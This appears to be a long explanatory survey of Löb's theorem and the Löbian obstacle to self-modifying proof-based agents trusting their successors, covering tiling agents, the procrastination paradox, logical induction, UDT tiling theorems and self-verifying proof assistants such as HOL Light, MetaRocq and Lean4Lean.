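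Even if we gave up the interpretation, the language would prove false statements about bots. DefectBot never cooperates, so "FairBot cooperates with DefectBot" amounts to □⊥, which is false because ⊥ has no proof. But the completeness principle and Löb's axiom prove ¬¬□⊥, so the language would refute the true statement that FairBot defects against DefectBot. The later modality satisfies the completeness principle, A → ▷A, so it cannot replace □ here.

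### Machine-checked proofs for arithmetic

The Agda proofs take syntax trees and quotation as given. For arithmetic, someone has to construct the provability predicate from addition and multiplication and prove that it satisfies the derivability conditions. Bailitis and colleagues proved Löb's theorem for arithmetic in Rocq, assuming that a suitable predicate exists, in work that began with Bailitis's bachelor's thesis, *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Coq* (2024). They also defined a candidate predicate in a version of Peano arithmetic with extra symbols for lists, and proved the first two conditions for it, but not the third. Bailitis's Isabelle development, *Löb's Theorem*, needs no such assumption and takes only about 100 lines. It relies on Paulson's earlier formalization of Gödel's theorems, which is about a theory of finite sets instead of numbers.

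In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) completed the construction within arithmetic, using Lean. They define a provability predicate and prove that it satisfies all three derivability conditions, so their general proofs of Löb's theorem and its internal version apply to it. Writing out formal derivations inside arithmetic would have been unmanageable, so they reason about an arbitrary model of the axioms and use Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that whatever holds in every model of the axioms can be proved from them. Their base theory is a fragment of Peano arithmetic that allows induction only for statements of the form "some number passes this mechanical check". They also give the first machine-checked proof of Solovay's theorem about GL.

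## What stops a proof-based agent from trusting a successor like itself?

Two FairBots cooperate because each can prove something about what the other will prove. An agent that builds a successor needs more, because it has to know that what the successor proves is true. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in a 2013 MIRI paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent design tiles if agents with that design are willing to build successors with the same design. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* defines the Löbian obstacle as the inability of agents that share the same axioms to prove that their successors' conclusions will be true.

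### An agent that acts only on proofs

Let T be a formal system and G a sentence that states the agent's goal, such as "nobody gets hurt". The agent takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action leads to G. If it finds no such proof, it does nothing, which we assume is harmless.

Suppose this agent, the parent, considers building a child that follows the same rule with the same T. The parent's rule requires a proof in T that building the child leads to G. Let b stand for "the child takes action b". The natural proof goes as follows:

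1. ⊢ b → □(b → G). The parent can read in the child's source code that the child acts only on proofs.
2. ⊢ □(b → G) → (b → G). If the child has a proof that the action leads to G, then it does.
3. ⊢ b → G, from lines 1 and 2.
4. Whatever the child does, G holds, so building the child leads to G.

Line 2 is an instance of the soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, T proves it only if T proves b → G, and in that case the parent doesn't need lines 1 and 2. The parent can therefore approve of the child only by showing separately, for each action the child might take, that it leads to G.

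This defeats the purpose of building a capable successor. A programmer can have good reasons to trust a chess program without knowing its moves, and someone who could work out all the moves in advance wouldn't need the program. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require that a parent be able to trust a child whose actions it can't predict, a condition that Demski and colleagues call the Vingean principle. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents reliable reasoning about one's future versions as part of the larger problem of keeping self-improving AI aligned with human interests.

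Adding the missing instances to T as axioms makes things worse. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows this for a slightly different agent, which has a safe fallback action and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent takes a suggestion only if it comes with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The diagonal lemma lets us define a system T that extends ordinary set theory (ZFC) and includes its own soundness schema. But then T proves that every possible action is at least as good as the child's fallback. T also proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, and the agent can find a proof in favour of any suggestion.

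The same failure appears in a small decision problem from *A simple model of the Loebstacle*. Each agent in an endless sequence can continue, quit or explode, and ideally they all continue. Each agent works down a list of claims of the form "this action has at least this much utility", from highest utility to lowest, and takes the action in the first claim that Peano arithmetic proves. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove the first claim on the list. Suppose the next agent's list starts with a claim about exploding. To show that its successor won't explode, an agent then has to show that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove.

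The obstacle also affects Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program designed to rewrite itself whenever it can prove that rewriting is better than carrying on. Fallenstein and Soares point out that such a machine cannot prove the consistency of a new machine that uses the same axioms. It also can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is. If its axioms were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might happen to "prove" that the best possible policy is best and then adopt it, and the machine can't rule this out.

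### Trusting only weaker systems

The simplest way to get line 2 is to give the child a weaker system than the parent's. Let T₀ be ZFC. T₁ is T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves A, then A" for every A, and T₂ is T₁ plus the axiom "if T₁ proves A, then A" for every A. Löb's theorem does not apply to these axioms, because each system's new axioms are about proofs in the previous system rather than its own.

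In a chain of three generations, the grandparent uses T₂ and wants to build a parent that uses T₁. The grandparent reads in the parent's code that it acts only on proofs in T₁, and T₂ contains the axioms that such proofs are correct, so the four-line argument works. The grandparent doesn't need to reason about the child, because the parent will build one only with a proof in T₁ that doing so is safe. The parent approves a child that uses T₀ by the same argument. The child can still act in the world, but it has no axioms about the correctness of anyone's proofs, so it cannot use the argument to approve a successor.

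An agent that starts with T₇ can rewrite itself seven times. The systems are all consistent if we assume ZFC together with a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a very large infinite set that set theorists often assume exists. But the designer has to fix the number of generations in advance. Each successor also reasons with fewer axioms than the agent that built it, whereas self-improvement is meant to produce more capable successors. Fallenstein and Soares don't find this solution satisfactory.

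### Herreshoff's waterfall

An endless chain of theories would avoid the countdown. Herreshoff found one, known as the waterfall, in which T₀ proves the soundness schema for T₁, T₁ proves it for T₂, and so on.

The construction needs a property ψ such that Peano arithmetic proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and every other instance, but not the general statement that ψ holds of all numbers. One choice for ψ(n) is "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC". If ZFC is consistent, Peano arithmetic can confirm each instance by checking one number, but it can't prove the general statement, which says that ZFC is consistent. Tₙ is Peano arithmetic with the axioms

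ψ(n) → (if Tₙ₊₁ proves A, then A).

Since Tₙ proves ψ(n), it proves everything an agent needs to approve a successor that uses Tₙ₊₁. That successor can approve one that uses Tₙ₊₂, and the process never has to stop.

All these systems are consistent if ZFC is, but they are unsound, as a puzzle about a button shows.

### The procrastination paradox

Suppose an agent's goal is for somebody to press a button at some time, and it does not matter when. At each step the agent can press the button or leave it to its successor. Agent n, which uses Tₙ, presses the button unless it finds a proof in Tₙ that a later agent will. Let Pₙ be the sentence "some agent after agent n presses the button". Tₙ proves Pₙ as follows:

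1. Agent n + 1 either presses the button or has found a proof of Pₙ₊₁ in Tₙ₊₁.
2. If it presses the button, Pₙ is true.
3. If it has found the proof, then Pₙ₊₁ is true, because Tₙ includes the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. An agent that comes after agent n + 1 also comes after agent n, so Pₙ is true.

The same argument works for every n, so every agent finds such a proof and doesn't press the button. Every Pₙ is therefore false.

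The systems nevertheless remain consistent. For each later agent, Tₙ can prove that this agent doesn't press the button. Refuting Pₙ requires one proof that no later agent presses it, and Tₙ cannot combine infinitely many separate proofs into one.

If all the agents use one system T that includes its own soundness schema, the same reasoning works, but T is then inconsistent anyway. If they all use ZFC, line 3 fails. The agents are identical, so "a later agent presses the button" is true exactly when ZFC does not prove it. It is therefore a version of Gödel's sentence, which ZFC does not prove if ZFC is consistent. So the first agent finds no proof and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox", and warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. The descending chain avoids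 the paradox because the agent with T₀ has no later agent it can rely on.

Replacing proofs with probabilities is not enough to solve the problem. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues designed a logic that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those probabilities. MIRI researchers also studied reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about what programs will output, even when those programs consult the oracle. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* notes that both looked like candidates for solving the tiling problem, but both fail on this form of the button problem.

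One participant in the discussion of that post found the paradox hard to take seriously, because infinite situations seem so unlikely and so many ways of reasoning fail on infinite problems. A deadline removes the paradox, since the last agent before it has to press the button. But the more general defect is that the waterfall's agents can prove that something good will eventually happen when it never does, and a designer would want to know which of their other conclusions are reliable.

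### Goals that say "never"

The reliable ones turn out to include many safety goals. In a note from a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, keeps the structure of the waterfall but weakens its axioms. Tₙ is now Peano arithmetic with the single axiom

ψ(n) → Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

If the goal is that something never happens, an agent needs to know only that its successor's system, Tₙ₊₁, is consistent to trust the successor's proofs that the goal is met. Take the goal "at no time is the world destroyed", and suppose a computer can check whether the world is destroyed by any given time. If this claim were false, the world would be destroyed by some time, and Tₙ₊₁ could prove this by simulating the world up to then. Tₙ₊₁ would therefore be inconsistent if it also proved the claim.

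The argument does not cover the statement "someone will eventually press the button". No finite check can show that this statement is false, so a consistent system may prove it even if it is false. These agents therefore can't use the reasoning in the procrastination paradox.

The proof that the new systems are consistent starts by supposing that ZFC is inconsistent and letting n be the smallest number that codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC.

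1. ψ(n) is then false, so the extra axiom of Tₙ does nothing, and Tₙ is equivalent to Peano arithmetic.
2. Tₙ₋₁ is equivalent to Peano arithmetic plus the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Tₙ₋₂ adds one more statement of this kind, and so on down to T₀.
3. ZFC proves that all the systems in such a finite tower are consistent. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", or equivalently "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".
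4. If T₀ really were inconsistent, ZFC could verify this and conclude that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent.

So T₀ is consistent if ZFC is. The other systems are then consistent too, because each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. If Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ could also prove that inconsistency, which would make Tₙ inconsistent. If all the systems are consistent, their axioms are true, so they are sound.

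Each system proves that the next one is consistent, which the next one can't prove itself. But Fallenstein shows that from some point on they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a system's strength, because ordinals can't decrease forever. Fallenstein and Soares extend the method from safety goals to agents that add up rewards over time, counting later rewards less, provided the rewards and discounts are computable.

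### An unknown number of steps

In another of the proposals from 2013, which is due to Fallenstein, parent and child use exactly the same system. Its name, parametric polymorphism, comes from programming, where it describes code that works in the same way for every type. The system Tκ is Peano arithmetic with an extra symbol κ, which stands for some number, and the following axioms for every statement A(κ):

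If κ > 0 and Tκ proves A(κ), then A(κ − 1).

The system does not determine the value of κ. Every axiom is true when κ is 0, because the condition κ > 0 fails. If every theorem is true when κ is n, then the axioms are also true when κ is n + 1. By induction, all theorems of Tκ are true for every value of κ.

The agent's goal must also mention κ. Suppose it is "nothing goes wrong for the next κ steps", and that the parent has checked that nothing will go wrong during the one step it takes to build the child. The parent can then argue in Tκ:

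1. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ > 0, the child will act only on a proof in Tκ that nothing will go wrong for κ steps from then. By the axiom, nothing will go wrong for κ − 1 steps.
3. Together with the step it takes to build the child, this makes κ steps.

The child can use the same argument to approve a grandchild, so agents of this kind can keep building successors forever. Löb's theorem doesn't make Tκ inconsistent, because the axiom for ⊥ implies only that Tκ is consistent if κ > 0, and Tκ can't prove that κ > 0.

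Someone studying these agents from outside can conclude that nothing ever goes wrong, since the theorem about κ steps holds for every number κ. The agents cannot conclude this because they reason as if κ were one unknown finite number. As far as they can prove, a successor more than κ steps away might be using an inconsistent system. They build it anyway because their goal doesn't extend beyond κ steps. The goal that somebody eventually presses the button is ruled out, since a goal must hold automatically when κ is 0. Parametric polymorphism therefore avoids the paradox by restricting which goals the agents can have.

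### Limited proof searches

Real agents can't search for proofs forever, so Löb's theorem might not apply to them if it depends on unlimited search. Write □ₖA for "A has a proof of at most k symbols". For any particular k, T proves □ₖA → A, because there are finitely many proofs of that length and a computer can check them all. If one of them proves A, T proves A, and otherwise T proves that □ₖA is false.

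So a parent can in principle trust a child that reads only proofs of up to a million symbols. But to establish trust this way, the parent has to go through every proof the child could find, which is the work it wanted to delegate. The parent would prefer a single argument that covers all sufficiently large limits on proof length.

In 2016 Andrew Critch proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem that applies to arguments of this kind. Let A(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that grows sufficiently faster than the logarithm of k. Suppose T proves that, for all large k, if A(k) has a proof within the limit f(k), then A(k) is true. Then T proves A(k) for all large k. The theorem shows that versions of FairBot with large enough search limits still cooperate, but it also brings back the obstacle for an agent that hopes to trust its successor by a general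 argument.

### Trust in one's later probabilities

Fallenstein and Soares concede that an agent can't realistically reason about the physical world by formal proof. They defend the model because proof is a natural tool for reasoning about a successor's source code, and because they expect similar problems in other frameworks. But Demski and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, which suggests that an agent that reasons with probabilities might find it easier to trust its successor.

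Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed the leading theory of such reasoning, logical induction, in 2016. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it computes for longer. The probabilities behave like prices in a betting market. By definition, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits against a logical inductor while risking only a limited amount.

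Logical inductors have a self-trust property that resembles the soundness schema. Roughly, an inductor's probability for A today, conditional on its giving A a probability above p on some later day, is at least about p. The property can hold because it is approximate. Consider the sentence "today's probability for this sentence is below one half", with a new version for each day. The inductor's probabilities for these sentences approach one half, and whether a given sentence is true depends on tiny differences from one half that the inductor cannot predict. The property allows for this by counting a probability just above p as only partly above p.

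An agent that trusts its later beliefs may still not trust its later actions, and Demski and colleagues describe several gaps between the two kinds of trust. They want to combine logical induction with updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. For an agent with ordinary uncertainty, that action depends on its initial probabilities. A logical inductor's initial probabilities are almost arbitrary because it has had no time to compute better ones, so commitments based on them could be terrible.

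The other main problem is the length of the sentences the agent must reason about. To plan for its later states of mind, the agent needs probabilities for sentences that describe them. But on any given day, a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence that lists all of those probabilities is much longer than any of the sentences they are assigned to. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified logical induction that handles such long sentences. An earlier attempt by Martín Soto and Demski to define UDT for logical inductors did not lead to a tiling theorem.

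### The tiling theorems of 2025

Demski and colleagues prove tiling theorems for UDT agents with idealized probabilities. Here an agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to modify it, so the theorems compare expected utilities instead of requiring a proof that the successor is right. All the theorems assume some form of fairness, meaning that the environment rewards or punishes agents for what they do, not how they think.

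The theorem is almost immediate for an agent that chooses its entire policy at once. Any policy that involves self-modification has the same outward effect as some policy without it, so in a fair environment neither is better. But such an agent works out every future action in advance, so it never has to trust a later self.

The more interesting version of UDT chooses its response to each situation separately, so its choices can be poorly coordinated. Suppose the agent has to press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of the first time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it believes it will probably press red on the other occasion, it presses red on this one too. It would then have a reason to modify itself, so a tiling theorem has to exclude such cases.

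The main theorem considers a modification, made in one situation, that forces the agent to take some action c in another. The proof has four steps:

1. By fairness, modifying oneself is worth exactly as much as only pretending to, in a case where one was going to do c anyway.
2. This is worth at most as much as the best possible pair of actions for the two situations.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well if it knows only that its action in the second situation will belong to such a best pair, without knowing which action that is.
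4. The agent knows that it will choose by its usual rule, and an assumption about coordination ensures that this rule picks the same action. So the agent expects to do at least as well without the modification.

The agent doesn't have to know what it will do in the second situation, so the theorem respects the Vingean principle, at least formally. Step 3 is an assumption called faith in joint argmax. It serves much of the purpose that the soundness schema served for the proof-based agent, since both imply that what a later decision procedure outputs is good. Demski and colleagues consider the assumption rather strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. They also assume that each modification changes the response to only one situation, and that the agent can calculate expectations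 about its own expectations.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens this assumption by allowing the agent to misjudge the value of its later choice by up to ε. This error does not grow in the rest of the proof, so the strength of the agent's preference for any self-modification is at most ε. The paper then considers an agent that learns over many rounds by testing hypotheses, each with recommended actions and a promised reward. Under further conditions, the agent's average error tends to zero, and so does the average strength of any preference for self-modification.

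One of these conditions is that the agent's action in one situation gives it no information about its action in the other. The example with the two buttons violates this condition. The paper offers two ways to do without it, either accepting a policy that may not be the best one or requiring the agent to keep exploring. A guarantee about averages also allows rare rounds in which the agent prefers a modification, and one such round may be enough if the change is permanent. Demski and colleagues make the related, more general point that an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent modification is, because it won't have seen all the consequences at any finite time.

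### If the outer level never changes

Engineers usually write the algorithm that trains an AI system, and the trained system does not rewrite it, which may be a reason to give the Löbian obstacle less weight. If the outer level of a learning system stays fixed while what it learns becomes very capable, researchers could try to establish the safety of the whole system from outside, using whatever axioms they like, and nobody would need to prove their own soundness. On this view, the obstacle matters for a system that rewrites itself completely on its way to superintelligence, but research on less ambitious systems can leave it aside.

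The usual reply is that a fixed training algorithm may produce a system that contains planners, and those planners may reason about self-improvement. To rule this out, researchers would need to understand what the algorithm learns. Knowing what it would eventually converge to isn't enough, because interesting learning systems take too long to converge. Supporters of the fixed outer level answer that a good enough guarantee for the whole system would imply that its parts are too limited to start improving themselves. That is true, but no one has such a guarantee for a system capable enough for this problem to arise.

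Amin proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that programs able to inspect and change themselves should have to supply a proof with every change. Progress in verification and large language models has made this idea more attractive. If the program that checks these proofs never changes, its designers can prove it correct once, in a stronger formal system, and every later change can rely on it. The obstacle returns when the self-modifying program proposes a new checker that accepts the same axioms, and the old checker requires a proof that whatever the new one accepts is true.

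## Does the everyday use of Löb induction weaken the obstacle for self-trusting agents?

Iris users apply Löb induction every day without running into a contradiction. Concluding from this that Löb's theorem isn't much of an obstacle for an AI agent would be mostly wrong, though part of the comparison holds up. Nobody seems to have defended that conclusion in print, but some of the literature comes close to suggesting it. *Löb's Theorem*, an Agda article by Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein, lists the induction rule for the "later" modality and cooperation between programs as two applications of one theorem. *Löb’s Theorem in Coq*, a seminar talk by Bailitis (2024), gives program verification with step indices as an example of the theorem's relevance beyond pure logic. Neither says that the theorem's use in verification makes it easier for an agent to trust its successor.

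### What engineers do with the rule

An engineer who wants to prove A first proves ▷A → A and then applies Löb induction to get A. An agent deciding whether to trust a successor wants □A → A itself, for statements A that it hasn't proved. Löb's theorem helps the engineer, who only has to prove the premise, but it is an obstacle for the agent, which can prove □A → A only when it can already prove A.

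The same restriction applies to ▷A → A, but Iris users don't notice it because they use that statement only to prove A. Successful Löb inductions are therefore no evidence against the obstacle, however many there are.

FairBot's cooperation with its copy is the counterpart among agents of an Iris proof, because there too we prove □A → A and obtain A. If the success of Löb induction is encouraging for anything in AI safety, it is encouraging for this kind of cooperation. At least one tiling researcher has lost interest in the proof-based version of the tiling problem but still expects Löb-style reasoning to matter for coordination between agents.

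The difference in meaning between the two modalities supports the same conclusion. The agent starts by knowing that its successor has found a proof. But the ▷ modality counts steps, and none of its rules let the agent infer that a statement is true because a proof of it exists.

### Where Iris users get their trust

Iris users do need a soundness statement at one point, when they conclude from an Iris proof that a program really behaves as specified. The adequacy theorem provides it, and that theorem is proved in Rocq or Lean, so Iris never has to prove its own soundness.

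The post *escaping the loebian obstacle* proposes something similar for agents. The agent reasons in a logic L and also believes, outside L, that L is sound. It then expects any proof in L to be correct, whoever found it, so it can delegate the search for proofs to subordinates with more computing power. A reply to the post objects that this only gives a new system, L′, which includes the belief that L is sound but not the belief that L′ is. The agent can therefore trust subordinates that use L, but not a successor like itself, which would use L′. Iris corresponds to L here and Rocq to L′, but nobody uses Iris to approve a new version of Rocq.

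People with experience in program verification have objected on more practical grounds that verification tools routinely prove useful facts about complicated programs, even though, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide a nontrivial property of behaviour for every program. An agent can also choose a successor that is easy to analyse. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many regions, record which regions can lead to which, and check the resulting finite machine exhaustively. It could also require a proof of safety with every modification.

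The usual reply is that the obstacle has nothing to do with undecidability and arises from demanding a proof with every modification. A designer who finds this demand reassuring assumes that a modification with a proof of safety is safe. The agent needs the same assumption when it designs a successor, but Löb's theorem prevents it from making it. If the agent understands the successor, it can rely on detailed analysis instead. But the first agent in a line of a million can't analyse the last one, whose designer is far more capable than the first agent. It has to argue that the last agent is safe because every agent along the way approved only safe successors. This explains the obstacle well, but it doesn't show how often a real system would need such an argument.

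### Proof assistants that verify themselves

Iris depends on Rocq or Lean, which raises the question of what those systems depend on. Several groups have used a proof assistant to verify itself or a closely related system, which tests the obstacle much better than Löb induction does. They usually verify the kernel, the small part of the program that checks proofs.

The kernel of HOL Light, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), consists of about 400 lines of the programming language OCaml. Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, set out to verify it in HOL Light. Gödel's second theorem rules out a proof in HOL that HOL is consistent, so he proved two results that come close:

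- HOL with one extra axiom proves that HOL is consistent.
- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

HOL builds all its types from truth values and "individuals" by forming function types. Without the axiom of infinity, which states that there are infinitely many individuals, a model needs only one individual. Every type is then finite, and the whole hierarchy of types fits inside any infinite set. Adding the axiom means that a model has to contain the natural numbers, the set of all sets of natural numbers, the set of all sets of those, and so on. HOL cannot prove that any set is large enough to contain all of these, so Harrison's extra axiom states that one exists. The axiom is not controversial, because ordinary set theory proves that there is such a set.

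The result for the weaker logic is useful because it covers the kind of bug Harrison was worried about. Almost all past implementation bugs in HOL provers involved renaming variables. HOL treats "x of type bool" and "x of type α" as different variables, so a function can take the first as its argument and always return the second. If the kernel carelessly replaces α with bool, the two variables become one, and the constant function turns into the identity function. Bugs like this lead to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity, so a proof about the weaker logic is evidence that the code is free of them.

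Harrison left out the rules for making definitions and modelled OCaml only approximately. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added these rules. They also generated a kernel in CakeML, another functional language, and proved that it produces only theorems that the logic allows. Their soundness theorem assumes that set theory has a model, which HOL can't prove. Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach built on this formalization in *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, where they call it by its nickname, Candle. A complete verified prover, also called Candle, followed in 2022.

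MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, does for Rocq what these projects did for HOL. Sozeau (2021), in *Touring the MetaCoq Project*, describes a formal definition of Rocq's type theory and a realistic type checker, with proofs that the checker is correct and complete. According to *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025), these proofs and the proof that the checker always finishes depend on normalisation, which MetaRocq assumes as an axiom. Normalisation means that computation with a well-typed expression always stops. It implies consistency, because a proof of a contradiction would compute to a value of the empty type, which has no values. If Rocq could prove normalisation for the whole of its own theory, it would prove its own consistency.

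Verification of Lean is less complete. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* presents a complete checker for Lean, written in Lean. It can check all of Mathlib and its own source code, and it runs 20 to 50% slower than the official C++ kernel. Carneiro has proved parts of the checker correct, and this work exposed a soundness bug in the official kernel. The largest gap in the theory concerns inductive types, which let users define types such as numbers and lists.

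Carneiro had earlier proved on paper that Lean is consistent if ZFC with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals is consistent. Lean 4 has new features that this proof doesn't directly cover. In the 2024 version of the Lean4Lean article, Carneiro reported an error in the earlier work that turned one of its theorems into a conjecture. The error leaves the consistency argument intact, but verifying the checker requires some form of that theorem. According to the abstract of the POPL talk *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), nobody had formalized Lean's soundness proof as of January 2026.

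### A system that approves its own updates

These projects prove that a checker is reliable, but they don't let a system act on that knowledge and replace itself. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, took this further step. They worked in the proof assistant HOL4, with a formal copy of HOL inside it. Their program takes a statement A and produces a theorem of the form

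if there is a large enough strongly inaccessible cardinal, and the inner HOL proves A, then A.

This is the soundness schema with a condition attached. The proof uses the cardinal to build a model of the inner HOL in which A has the same meaning as outside. Whatever the inner HOL proves is true in that model, so if it proves A, A is true outside too.

The inner proof of A may not assume the cardinal. Fallenstein and Kumar show that making the assumption part of A doesn't help. The program still produces a theorem, but the theorem requires a certain type to be smaller than itself, which is impossible. Using a second type for the inner cardinal works, but the outer system must then assume two cardinals, one larger than the other. In general, trusting proofs that assume n nested cardinals requires assuming n + 1. Fallenstein had hoped the project would reveal difficulties overlooked in the theory,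 and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that it did. The most important came from HOL's polymorphism, its use of variables that stand for types.

Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with an updated version. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Let C(t) mean that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals. The initial version, v₀, installs an update v only with a proof that C(t) implies Safe(t, v) for every t. Suppose we have verified v₀ apart from its replacement mechanism. The rest of the argument is short:

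1. To show Safe(t + 1, v₀), it is enough to show Safe(t, v) for every update v that v₀ accepts.
2. If v₀ accepts v, the inner HOL proves that C(t) implies Safe(t, v) for every t.
3. By the reflection theorem, C(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v).
4. So C(t + 1) implies Safe(t + 1, v₀).

Line 4 is the property that v₀ demands of its updates, so an updated version can use the same argument to approve a further update, even one that changes the replacement mechanism. To conclude that v₀ is safe for any number of updates, we have to assume C(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar get a model of this assumption from ZFC with a Mahlo cardinal, which is much stronger than assuming a single inaccessible cardinal but not unusual in set theory.

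Milawa, a theorem prover that can replace its own proof checker, needs no such cardinals because its requirement for replacements is weaker. As Fallenstein and Kumar describe it, Milawa accepts a new checker if it has a proof that the old checker could already prove every sentence the new one can. In symbols, the requirement is □new A → □old A, which does not assert A itself. The requirement holds trivially if the two checkers are identical. Anyone who trusts the first checker can therefore trust all its replacements, which may be faster but can't prove anything the first couldn't.

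An agent could approve successors in the same way, by checking that they rely only on proofs it would accept. It would then know that a successor has a proof that the goal will be met, but not that the goal will be met. Someone outside the original system who trusts it could draw that conclusion from the proof.

Proof assistants can mostly manage without that step. Fallenstein and Kumar cite a survey in which Harrison found no evidence that reflection makes any otherwise infeasible proof technique feasible, although it can save a lot of time. A proof assistant can usually construct the actual proof instead of arguing that one exists. An agent can't do this for proofs that its successor has yet to find.

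### Falling indices and falling trust

In the argument about the operating system, t is the number of updates remaining, just as a step index is the number of steps a program has left. It also measures how much the system has to assume, like the subscripts in the descending chain of theories T₂, T₁ and T₀. The step index and the chain therefore share a structure in which a claim at level t + 1 depends only on claims at level t. The reasoning is sound because the levels cannot descend forever.

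The proof assistant Nuprl has had a rule with this structure since 1990. It lets users infer A from "A is provable", but each use of the rule has a level, and the proof that A is provable may use the rule only at lower levels. Fallenstein's κ resembles ▷ even more closely, because both leave the number implicit. A goal that mentions κ has to hold automatically when κ is 0, just as ▷A holds at index 0 whatever A is.

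The comparison also fits Herreshoff's waterfall. Löb induction is unsound if indices can decrease forever. The waterfall is an infinite sequence of theories in which each trusts the next, and these theories prove false statements. But this doesn't hold in general, because Fallenstein's weaker version of the waterfall is also infinite but is sound.

Iris resembles the chain of theories but differs in the axioms it needs. Its rules are the same at every index, and its adequacy theorem covers runs of any length without further axioms, whereas each step down the chain uses up axioms, which limits the number of rewrites from the start. Fallenstein and Kumar's system has no fixed limit, but only because they assume more cardinals at the start.

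We can see what Löb induction itself could contribute by considering a simpler operating system whose updates must leave the replacement mechanism unchanged. We call a version well-behaved if it does nothing wrong before the next update, and safe if it is well-behaved and, one update later, every version it has accepted is safe. We want to show that every well-behaved version with the original mechanism is safe.

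1. By Löb induction, we may assume that this claim holds one update later.
2. Let v be a well-behaved version with the original mechanism. It accepts an update w only if w has the same mechanism and comes with a proof that w is well-behaved.
3. So w is well-behaved.
4. By the assumption in line 1, w is safe. This holds for every w that v accepts, so v is safe.

Löb induction handles the endless series of updates. Line 3 infers a statement from the fact that it has a proof, which requires an instance of the soundness schema that Löb induction does not provide. Because the checker never changes, its designers can prove its soundness once, in a stronger system. Löb induction would therefore be useful in verifying a self-modifying system, but it does not weaken the Löbian obstacle.

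### Partial correctness and procrastination

*A simple model of the Loebstacle* observes that the strongest patches for the problem of self-trust lead to inconsistency, while weaker ones can lead to indefinite procrastination. Program logics have a similar pair of failures. Iris would be inconsistent without ▷. Even with ▷, it can be used to prove any specification for a function that only calls itself. The agents in the procrastination paradox behave like this function because each one passes the task of pressing the button to the next.

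The likeness becomes exact if we weaken the agents' claim to "if some agent stops passing on the task, somebody presses the button". This is vacuously true, as is the Iris theorem that if the function returns, its result is correct. That theorem is weak because it doesn't show that the function returns. But the agents in the waterfall prove the unconditional claim that somebody will press the button, which is false.

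One formula provable in Iris looks like the agents' mistake. It is the termination statement ∃n. ▷ⁿH, which is provable even for programs that run forever. This is harmless because the adequacy theorem yields no claim about real runs from it. Engineers act on the conclusions of the adequacy theorem, whereas the agents act directly on what their theories prove.

The remedies are also alike in that both require someone to supply a quantity that runs out, which Löb induction doesn't provide. In Transfinite Iris this quantity is the budget, and in the button example it is a deadline for pressing the button.

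### How far present systems face the obstacle

Most current AI systems don't try to prove that their successors are trustworthy. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes its name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but replaces that machine's proofs with tests. It edits its own code and evaluates each new version on programming benchmarks. Löb's theorem doesn't limit this process, because the process doesn't depend on proving anything about the new version.

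Testing has other limits. Writing about proof assistants, Carneiro argues that tests are best at catching frequent errors with small consequences. Soundness bugs are rare, and they tend to occur where the developer never thought to test. If the failure we fear in a successor is also rare and serious, or appears only outside the test environment, good test results are weak evidence against it.

When AI systems write proofs, people usually have a separate program check them. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes a general-purpose AI that translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that the code is correct for every possible input. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions by one of its models to ten mathematical problems on which no one had made progress for at least a decade, each with a proof that Lean can check. *A sound pure type system with ranks as sorts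 and Type-in-Type* (2026) includes a difficult normalization proof that an AI supplied and the researchers formalized in Rocq so that a simple, sound algorithm would check it.

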